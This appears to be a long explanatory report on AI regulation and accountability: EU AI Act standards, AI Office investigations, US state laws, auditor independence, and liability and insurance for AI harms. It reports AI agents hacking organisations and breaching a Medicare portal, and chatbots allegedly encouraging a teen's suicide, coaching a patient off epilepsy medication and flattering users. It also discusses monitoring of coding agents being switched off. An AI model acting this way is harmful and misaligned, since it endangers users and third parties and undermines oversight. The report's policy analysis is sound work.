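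The EU then delayed the law's high-risk duties, partly because the standards weren't ready. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said that standards and guidelines had to be in place first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The same article mentions lobbying by large technology companies and concerns from Washington, so the missing standards may not have been the only reason. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

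The Commission had wanted the new start dates to depend on whether standards or other support were ready. Legislators set fixed dates instead, according to *AI governance*, a guide by the software company WunderGraph. That was probably wise, because any company that wanted to delay the duties would otherwise have had a reason to slow down the standards committee.

The dates are fixed, though, so a late standard leaves companies little time to adopt it. If JTC 21 publishes the logging standard at the end of May 2027 and the Commission takes as long to cite it as it took with EN 18286, companies will have about three months to adopt it before December. In February 2026 the Commission said it could issue guidance to fill gaps. It had no plans at that point to write its own "common specifications", which the Act allows when standards are missing or inadequate.

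### The Code of Practice

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These duties have applied since August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission hadn't yet requested standards for them. Companies use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the meantime.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took comments from about a thousand participants, held separate workshops with the companies that make the models, and finished in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk, a tenth of California's threshold.

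By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went well beyond the Act. A signatory can point to the Code to show how it meets its duties, while a company that hasn't signed has to explain its own approach to the AI Office. But the Code gives no presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited can give.

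The Code was supposed to make the Act more specific, but parts of the Code also need interpreting. Commitment 8 requires companies to give "appropriate" resources to the people who manage systemic risk and to promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is entirely about this commitment. It concentrates on the measure that divides responsibility for risk into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report interprets the wording as a court would, from its ordinary meaning, the surrounding law and its purpose. It then compares the measure with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the result into a checklist. A lawyer with some experience of banking or aviation could do this kind of work without any background in machine learning.

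### Who should settle the number?

The choice between 5 points and 2 is a judgement about how much unequal treatment of job applicants society should accept. Elected legislators would normally make that judgement, but under this system a committee might. The Commission monitors the committee and can refuse to cite a standard, but it told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere in technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. Either number might well meet those requirements. Parliament can object only after the Commission has cited the standard.

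Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that AI standard-setting is "dominated by a few large companies". It wants JTC 21 to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and it wants consultants to name their clients. It relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and in 2024 that the public must be able to read them.

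The Commission replied by citing a survey that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent to the committee's experts in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an "independent" could be a consultant with corporate clients, the kind of tie the campaigners want to know about. A headcount also gives someone who attends twice a year the same weight as someone who drafts every week. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission has no official figures of its own.

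Some of the Commission's other replies are better. Writing standards requires people who know how companies build AI systems, and companies are the main users of the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the working group on risk and quality management. The trade unions lead the inclusiveness task group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. Large companies don't seem to have the committee to themselves, though formal positions don't show whose wording ends up in the final text.

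The Commission's case on transparency is poor. It rejected the rules that apply to its own expert groups because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies. But JTC 21 could publish a list of participants' employers without excluding anyone. The Commission also said it would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. They own the copyright in the standards, which their members sell, and it is hard to see how a list of employers would reduce sales. At present, participants may not reveal who said what in a meeting without consent, unless it is in the official minutes.

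The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in April 2026 that important issues remained (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her recommendations don't bind the Commission.

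A reform the Commission proposed in October would help with some of this. It would add transparency duties, make harmonised standards free to access, and require national bodies to charge small firms less to take part, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). It would also cut the average time to write a standard to four years, which may leave unpaid participants less time to read drafts. Parliament and the member states still have to approve it.

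For now, the easiest way to take part is to comment during an enquiry. Anyone from a country with a CEN or CENELEC member may do so without joining a committee, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN (2025) counted 31 national bodies that take comments online. If JTC 21 plans to skip the formal vote, even a good amendment won't appear in the first version that companies use, so it is worth asking about this before commenting.

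## Supervision: investigating and auditing AI companies

A code of practice or a standard does little unless someone can check whether companies follow it. In the EU, the AI Office has had that job for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The companies' duties had started a year earlier, and the European Commission says the Office held technical compliance dialogues with them during that year.

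A full case starts with a signal that something is wrong, followed by a request for information, an evaluation of the model, preliminary findings, the company's defence, a decision and an appeal. By late November 2026, the only steps the Commission had made public were requests for information, so outsiders have not yet seen how the later stages work.

### The signal

Suppose an engineer at a model provider discovers that the company has switched off the monitoring of its coding agents to save computing power. The engineer can report this through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, a secure inbox for people who work with AI providers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the engineer can answer follow-up questions there without giving a name. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for complaints about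 that model's provider. The public complaints tool requires a name and doesn't cover the duties of model providers, so an ordinary user couldn't use it to report the missing monitoring.

Companies also report on themselves. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission, before they told the public, that their models had hacked other organisations, according to officials quoted by The Financial Express.

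A case handler receives the engineer's report, checks that the AI Office has authority over the company and looks up what the company has said about monitoring. If the company signed the Code of Practice, it has probably described its monitoring in a safety document, which the handler can compare with the engineer's report. An enforcement lawyer identifies the duty the company may have broken, here most likely the duty to reduce systemic risks. A technical officer judges whether unmonitored agents could do serious damage, and an economist finds out how many other businesses depend on the model, in case the Office later wants to restrict it.

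### The request for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in the last week of August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

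Lawyers had to work out whether these requests were binding. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the AI Act's new rules for certain AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request but can be fined for a misleading reply. The older rules for models don't treat "simple" requests separately, and Mondaq calls the requests legally binding. That reading seems better, and a provider that didn't answer because of the title would be taking a large risk.

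Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

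The wording of a request strongly affects the answer. If the Office asks the provider in the example to "describe your monitoring", it will probably get a flattering description of how well the system works when it is on. The technical officer would ask for the share of agent sessions monitored on each day since March and the log of changes to the monitoring software. The lawyer adds the legal basis, the purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines. The case handler then follows up on late answers and flags any answers that contradict each other.

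### Testing the model by order

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to the source code, the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the infrastructure running the model. This access can extend to everything the provider's employees can access. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.

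Those terms are much stronger than the ones the outside assessors negotiated with OpenAI and Anthropic. They matter in this example because the suspected fault is in how the company runs its agents, and testers who could only send prompts to the model would never see it. The technical officer could plant harmless but forbidden actions in a few hundred agent sessions and count how many the monitoring caught.

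The Commission still needs people and secure machines to use this access. It is building its own test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, and that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has become its Lead Scientific Adviser.

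In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before the rest of the procedure is finished, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement looks likely at first sight. The economist's list of dependent businesses is important here, because a hospital group that built its appointment system on the model would need time to replace it.

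### Findings and defence

The enforcement lawyer next writes the preliminary findings, which set out what the Commission thinks the company did wrong. To fine the company, the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently. An email in which a manager approves switching off the monitoring to save money would be far more useful for this than many more test results.

The lawyer also has to think about who will read the evidence. The company receives every document that the findings mention, with confidential parts blacked out, and its outside advisers can normally see the whole file without redactions. Even an anonymous report can reveal who wrote it if only four people knew about the change. To protect the engineer, the lawyer would therefore try to prove the case from the company's own change log and leave the original report out of the findings.

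The company has at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages of 4,700 characters each, or about 40,000 words, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. A team of lawyers, economists and technical experts may have only three weeks to read the file, find its weak points and write the reply.

Only outside advisers named in advance may see the unredacted file, and none may be employees of the company. If an adviser takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years after the investigation, both the adviser and the company must tell the Commission. The requirement to use outside advisers creates work for law firms and economic consultancies, and for independent machine learning experts, who have rarely had a formal role in such legal cases.

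### The decision and the fine

The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (AI Act, Article 101).

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is as a share of its turnover. The actual fine can be far lower than the maximum, since the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted.

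The economist helps to choose the size of the fine. If the larger company saved €300 million by switching off the monitoring, even the maximum fine would make this unprofitable on average only if the company had a more than 50% chance of paying it. An economist working for the defence would argue that the company saved much less, or that it would have saved the same amount lawfully anyway.

The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and these orders may matter more than fines. Edwin Weijdema, of the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. That is plausible, because an order to turn the monitoring back on would solve the problem in days, while a legal dispute over the fine could last years.

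A company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The enforcement lawyer helps defend the decision, and the technical officer may have to explain a test run several years earlier on a model no longer in use, so the work requires good records from the first day.

The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, but each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. If the monitoring resumed in September 2026 and the Office sent its request in March 2027, the deadline would move from September 2031 to March 2032. Further steps could extend it to September 2036, and time spent in court doesn't count.

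*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft with similar rules for AI systems rather than models. This summer, the AI Office gained direct authority over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and over systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The Commission planned to adopt the draft by the end of 2026.

### Seventy people and six-year contracts

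The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The two units that do most of the supervision had 72 of them, 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI said only about 35 people worked on enforcement, and argued that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

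The Commission has advertised about 40 more enforcement posts for 2027, subject to the budget. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that these would bring the two units to around 112 people, still well below the 200 that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for. At least two employees had left for UK AISI, which has more money.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists four kinds of post:

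- Legal officers need a law degree and two or three years of work on EU digital, competition or product safety law, including hands-on experience of audits, investigations or other compliance work.
- Technology specialists include machine learning engineers, but also social scientists who study AI's effects and people who combine knowledge of AI with expertise in a risk such as biological weapons.
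- Operations specialists sort incoming messages, track deadlines and prepare briefings. They do much of what a case handler does.
- Paralegals manage case files and review evidence. They need a relevant diploma and two years' experience, but not a law degree.

The call lists the economics of AI under "technology specialist", alongside forecasting, and has no separate profile for economists, so an economist who searches only for economist vacancies would miss it.

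Applicants must be EU citizens, speak two EU languages and pass a selection test. The call closed in September, but the Commission said it would search the applications whenever a post came up. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. A case can last longer than that, so some of the people who start the Office's first investigations will have to leave before the courts rule on them. The Office should probably offer its best investigators permanent jobs, since the companies it regulates have permanent legal teams.

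Even a well-staffed Office would face political pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. An open letter that Uuk describes asks EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. It also asks for the capacity to check what companies declare, such as how much compute they use. Such checks would create more work for technical officers.

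### The Medicare breach

Supervisors can't investigate an incident until they know about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Notice of the breach came in September, and OpenAI appeared before an Australian inquiry in October. The Straits Times described the company as contrite but said it had avoided full public scrutiny (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

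Officials in this position have different work at each stage. In June, only people watching the portal's traffic could have caught the agent, and an unusual visitor is easy to miss among millions of ordinary requests. After the notice in September, security staff had to preserve the logs, fix the vulnerability and establish what the agent had accessed. Lawyers had to decide whether the breach was serious enough to notify patients under Australian privacy law, and policy advisers had to prepare ministers for questions. Many organisations delete old logs to save space, so records from June might have been gone by September.

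Before the October hearing, staff had to use the technical record to write questions that an executive couldn't answer with an apology, such as "When did an employee first see evidence of the breach?" rather than "Do you take security seriously?" They also had to decide which evidence the inquiry could hear in public, since a detailed account of the attack might help someone repeat it.

A shorter reporting deadline in the company's home state wouldn't necessarily have helped, because California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, and that office has no general duty to notify the Australian government.

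### State laws and the jobs they create

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the €20 billion company in the example, the EU's maximum fine is more than 200 times New York's $3 million maximum.

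The New York law also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will need people to read the companies' plans, compare them with what happened in an incident and write an annual report. A former bank examiner would find much of this familiar. To meet the 72-hour deadline, the companies need someone on call, even on weekends, who can decide whether an odd event counts as an incident.

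Two Californian bills from 2025 proposed a larger role for private organisations. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve independent bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. It would mostly have created jobs in the certification bodies, writing criteria and testing models against them. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about their misconduct. The agency would have needed a smaller staff to run the register and investigate complaints, and audit firms would have needed compliance staff.

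The two ideas work better together. If a certificate protects developers in court, they have a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, so the state needs a way to remove lenient certifiers.

The federal government may try to override such laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal legislation. Congress could override the states directly. But according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI. Their win probably makes a broad override without strong federal rules less likely.

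### When the audited company pays

Private auditors can add people and skills that governments lack, but the companies they audit usually choose and pay them. Financial auditors have had this problem for much longer. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen risked losing both sums if it challenged Enron's accounts. Enron collapsed the following year, after it emerged that its accounts had hidden large debts.

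Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a company listed in the United States still pays its auditor, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose work is audited, does the hiring. Auditors may not sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, the partner in charge must change every five years, and a public board inspects the audit firms.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where some factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some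 of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. Because the changes were made together, the main results can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment alone.

A company's safety practices are harder to re-measure than a smokestack's emissions. Two competent AI auditors could disagree in good faith about whether monitoring is adequate, so a repeat audit would catch fewer biased reports than in pollution auditing. This makes the choice of auditor more important, which is a good argument for having a regulator make it.

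Under the EU's rules for AI evaluations, the Commission appoints the outside experts, not the provider. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object to an expert but can't pick a replacement.

These rules could be awkward for the most experienced evaluators. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, for example, all have agreements with OpenAI. The Commission only has to take such ties into account, so it could still appoint them. Accenture would have much more to explain because of its commercial ties to Anthropic. An evaluator who wants to work for regulators later should consider these rules before signing a contract with a developer, and should keep a record of who paid for what.

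Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The board committee resembles the one that Sarbanes-Oxley requires, and it could help if its members are independent and the auditor reports directly to them. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that dislikes an auditor's report could replace the auditor, and no regulator could fine it under the accord for doing so.

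The accord may still create work for auditors sooner than any statute. Someone offered one of these jobs should ask who can dismiss the auditor, who sees the report before the board does, and whether the audit firm sells the company anything else.

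## Liability and insurance: who pays when AI causes harm

Fines go to the state, so a person harmed by an AI system usually has to sue to get any money. Liability law decides whether that person bears the cost or can pass it on to someone else, such as the developer. Insurance then spreads the cost among many companies. Most of the prominent American cases since 2024 concern chatbots and their users' mental health, and the two sides still disagree on basic questions, such as whether a chatbot is a product.

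### Choosing whom to sue

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. That October, she sued the start-up that ran the app, its two founders, and Google.

Lawyers for injured people usually work for a share of whatever the client wins, often a third or more, and get nothing if the client loses, so they ask early on who can pay. Google could pay, and it had just agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character Technologies' model and had rehired the start-up's founders. In its order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted two possible grounds for holding Google liable. Garcia could try to prove that Google had supplied a component of the app and played a substantial part in integrating it,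 or that Google had knowingly helped the start-up distribute a defective product.

*Judge* (2025), a legal news report from Mealey's, overstates this as a finding that Google's involvement "imputes liability to it". At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Google has said it had no role in designing or managing the start-up's models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026).

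Defence lawyers do much of their most valuable work at this point by writing the motion to dismiss, in which they argue that the claimant would lose even if every alleged fact were true. The founders also argued that a Florida court had no power over them, and the judge let Garcia collect evidence on that question before ruling.

State attorneys general can sue without representing a particular victim. On 14 October 2026, eight of them filed separate suits against OpenAI, largely over safety claims they consider unfounded. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, which the same lawyers had prepared. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states may now answer many of the same questions differently.

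### What the claimant has to prove

Negligence is legal responsibility for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Economists often define reasonable care with a formula from Learned Hand, an American judge who used it in a 1947 case about a barge that sank while nobody was on board to look after it. In its modern form, a precaution is due when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it reduces the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss.

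Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of enabling a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage. Better monitoring would cost $3 million a year and halve the chance, cutting the expected loss from $10 million a year to $5 million. The $5 million saved is more than the monitoring costs, so a developer that goes without it is negligent.

In a real case nobody knows that the chance is 1 in 1,000. An economist may testify about the cost of the monitoring and an engineer about how often it works, but a jury usually decides what a reasonable company would have done. A company that followed a technical standard can offer this as evidence of care but may still lose. Claimants can sometimes avoid arguing about what was reasonable by showing that the company broke a safety law, a theory called negligence per se. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT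 Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of eight early ChatGPT cases rely on this theory.

Product liability is a form of strict liability. It concerns the state of the product, so a company that sells a defective one can be liable even if it was careful. When the alleged defect is in the design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, and they weigh that design's costs against its benefits. This test is close to the Hand formula. National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it calls product liability "a very low bar" for claims about AI systems with millions of users.

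The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, have to meet this test. They say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule that took her off her anti-seizure drug in about 25 days, and that she died shortly afterwards. Their complaint cites the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, under which users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less force. The family argues from this that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. But more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and OpenAI's lawyers could reply that a ban on discussing prescriptions would leave many of them worse off. The family would do better to propose a narrower limit, such as a refusal to write schedules for stopping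 a drug.

Strict liability also applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and requires no defect. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Courts usually ask whether an activity stays highly dangerous even when people take care, and whether it is in common use. Chatbots are very widely used, so the argument would probably fail for them. It has a better chance in a case about an experiment with a model that can hack.

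### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability law developed around physical goods. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had fallen seriously ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what to eat. The court held that the physical book was a product but the ideas in it were not. It accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them as tools. A chatbot is like the encyclopedia when it explains mushrooms, but it is more like a chart when it tells a particular user what to do next.

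Garcia's lawyers tried to separate the app from its output by objecting to missing age checks and filters, which they said were not speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. The judge agreed that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from design defects and not from ideas expressed in the app. She also declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. FIRE, a free-speech group, objected that she had underestimated the ruling's implications for the First Amendment.

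Claimants against social media companies have succeeded with the same distinction. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube because there was substantial evidence that design features had harmed the claimant, regardless of the content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal.

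The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot. Instagram designs its endless feed and users post the photographs in it, whereas a chatbot's flattery is both a result of its design and part of what it writes. The developer can therefore claim that almost any complaint about design is really about speech, but it can't easily blame someone else for the words. That makes Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, less useful to AI companies.

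In suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). The claimants have since amended their suits, and *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 25 November that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too. A ruling that ChatGPT isn't a product would leave the claimants with theories such as negligence, which are slower and more expensive to prove.

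### Documents and experts

If a claim survives the motion to dismiss, the case enters what Americans call discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other. Claimants want safety tests, internal warnings and chat logs. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that a former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Discovery is usually much slower, because junior lawyers spend months deciding which of several million messages are relevant and which can be withheld.

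Courts can combine this work. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son, Adam, to take his own life. A judge has since ordered their case to be coordinated with 11 others in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The claimants who requested coordination expected the cases to involve terabytes of data and many of the same witnesses. The Raines opposed it, which is understandable because the February order put all 12 cases on hold until a coordinating judge was appointed. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents claimants, announced three more cases in October, and Bernard and Hendrix say the group expects its new cases to join the rest.

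Expert witnesses then have to explain what caused the harm. In the Wan case the medical examiner found that she had died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her drug level was about a fifth of the bottom of the usual therapeutic range, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. But some people with epilepsy die this way while taking their medicine. An epidemiologist would ask how much stopping the drug raises the risk. If it multiplies the risk by R, the probability that stopping caused a given death is roughly

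(R − 1) / R

If stopping triples the risk, two of every three such deaths would not otherwise have happened, so the probability that stopping caused the death is 67%. Civil claimants need to show that their account is more likely than not, so in this simple version stopping must more than double the risk (R above 2). The defence's expert would look for reasons why Wan's risk was already high, such as the severity of her epilepsy.

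The family must also prove that ChatGPT caused her to stop. She was already worried that the drug was affecting her speech before job interviews, and she might have stopped taking it without any advice. But the New York Times found that she had expressed concern about the taper at least 158 times, and ChatGPT could have answered differently each time. A machine learning expert could run her messages through the same model a thousand times, then through a version with the missing limit added, and count how often each produced advice to call a doctor. The expert would need the old model for this test, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT the day after she died. A claimant's lawyer should therefore demand early that the company preserve a copy.

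Plaintiffs face a further problem when a user harms someone else, because courts often treat a crime as breaking the chain of causation between the product and the injury. In the Florida State cases, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In Raine, it blamed the boy's own "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Misuse is an ordinary legal defence, but jurors may dislike hearing it about a 16-year-old.

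### Settlement, and what is left to pay it

Most civil cases settle because both sides can expect to do better than they would at trial. Suppose a family suing a company over a relative's death has a 30% chance of winning $10 million, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. The family can expect to gain $2 million from a trial ($3 million minus costs), so it should accept any offer above that. The company can expect to lose $4 million ($3 million plus costs), so it should pay any amount below that. The lawyers negotiate between those two figures. An economist helps by estimating the $10 million, for instance from the support the relative would have given the family.

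Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in January 2026. Duffy (2026) reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the terms were not available. Settling spared the families years of uncertainty, but it left no jury verdict or appeal ruling on whether the app was a product, and it gave insurers no public figure for what such a claim costs.

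The start-up's bankruptcy filing on 12 October created a different problem for families with later claims against it. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). When it filed, it had debts of more than $50 million and a baseline bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high development costs as well as what its chief executive called "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

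Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says that the company wants to sell its assets free of all claims, as far as the law allows, and that a court would consider the sale on 3 and 4 December. A buyer would then get the technology without the lawsuits. Injured people who haven't settled would normally have to share what is left with other creditors, or pursue someone else. Garcia had alleged that the Google deal left behind "a shell of a company". Her lawyers were right to want Google in the case, whether or not that description was fair in 2024.

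### When the company can't pay

A company that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this weakness of liability in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose the developer has only $1 billion, and $3 million of monitoring would halve a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that causes a $10 billion loss. Under strict liability, the developer would lose its $1 billion if the attack happened, but no more. Its expected payment is therefore $1 million a year without the monitoring and $0.5 million with it. It won't spend $3 million to save $0.5 million, even though the public would gain $5 million.

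Negligence gives the developer a slightly stronger incentive to monitor. A developer that takes due care owes nothing, so the monitoring would save it the whole $1 million, but that is still less than the monitoring costs. The developer would need assets of $6 billion under strict liability, or $3 billion under negligence, before the monitoring paid for itself. The largest AI companies have more than either amount, but many start-ups that build on their models do not, and a big enough disaster would bankrupt any company.

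One remedy is compulsory insurance. If the law required the developer to carry $10 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $10 million a year without the monitoring and $5 million with it. Spending $3 million on monitoring would therefore save the developer $5 million in premiums. This works only if the insurer can check that the monitoring is on and someone will sell that much cover. American nuclear operators have had to carry liability insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and in return Congress capped their liability. Each now buys about $500 million of private cover per site, and all contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion.

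Weil supports compulsory insurance but also proposes punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the harm done, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose the same weakness also gives the developer a 1-in-50 yearly chance of a $50 million accident. The developer could never pay for $9 billion of the catastrophe, which averages $9 million a year. To charge it that amount in advance, courts would add $450 million to the damages for each small accident, because a 1-in-50 chance of paying $450 million also averages $9 million a year. If the monitoring halves both risks, it now saves the developer $5.5 million a year, compared with $1 million without the punitive damages.

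This method might not be enough on its own, because it depends on the two kinds of accident having the same cause. A developer that found a cheap way to prevent only the small ones would escape the punitive damages and leave the catastrophe as likely as before. American law is another obstacle, since most states reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the $450 million is just under that level, at nine times.

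### Bills and directives

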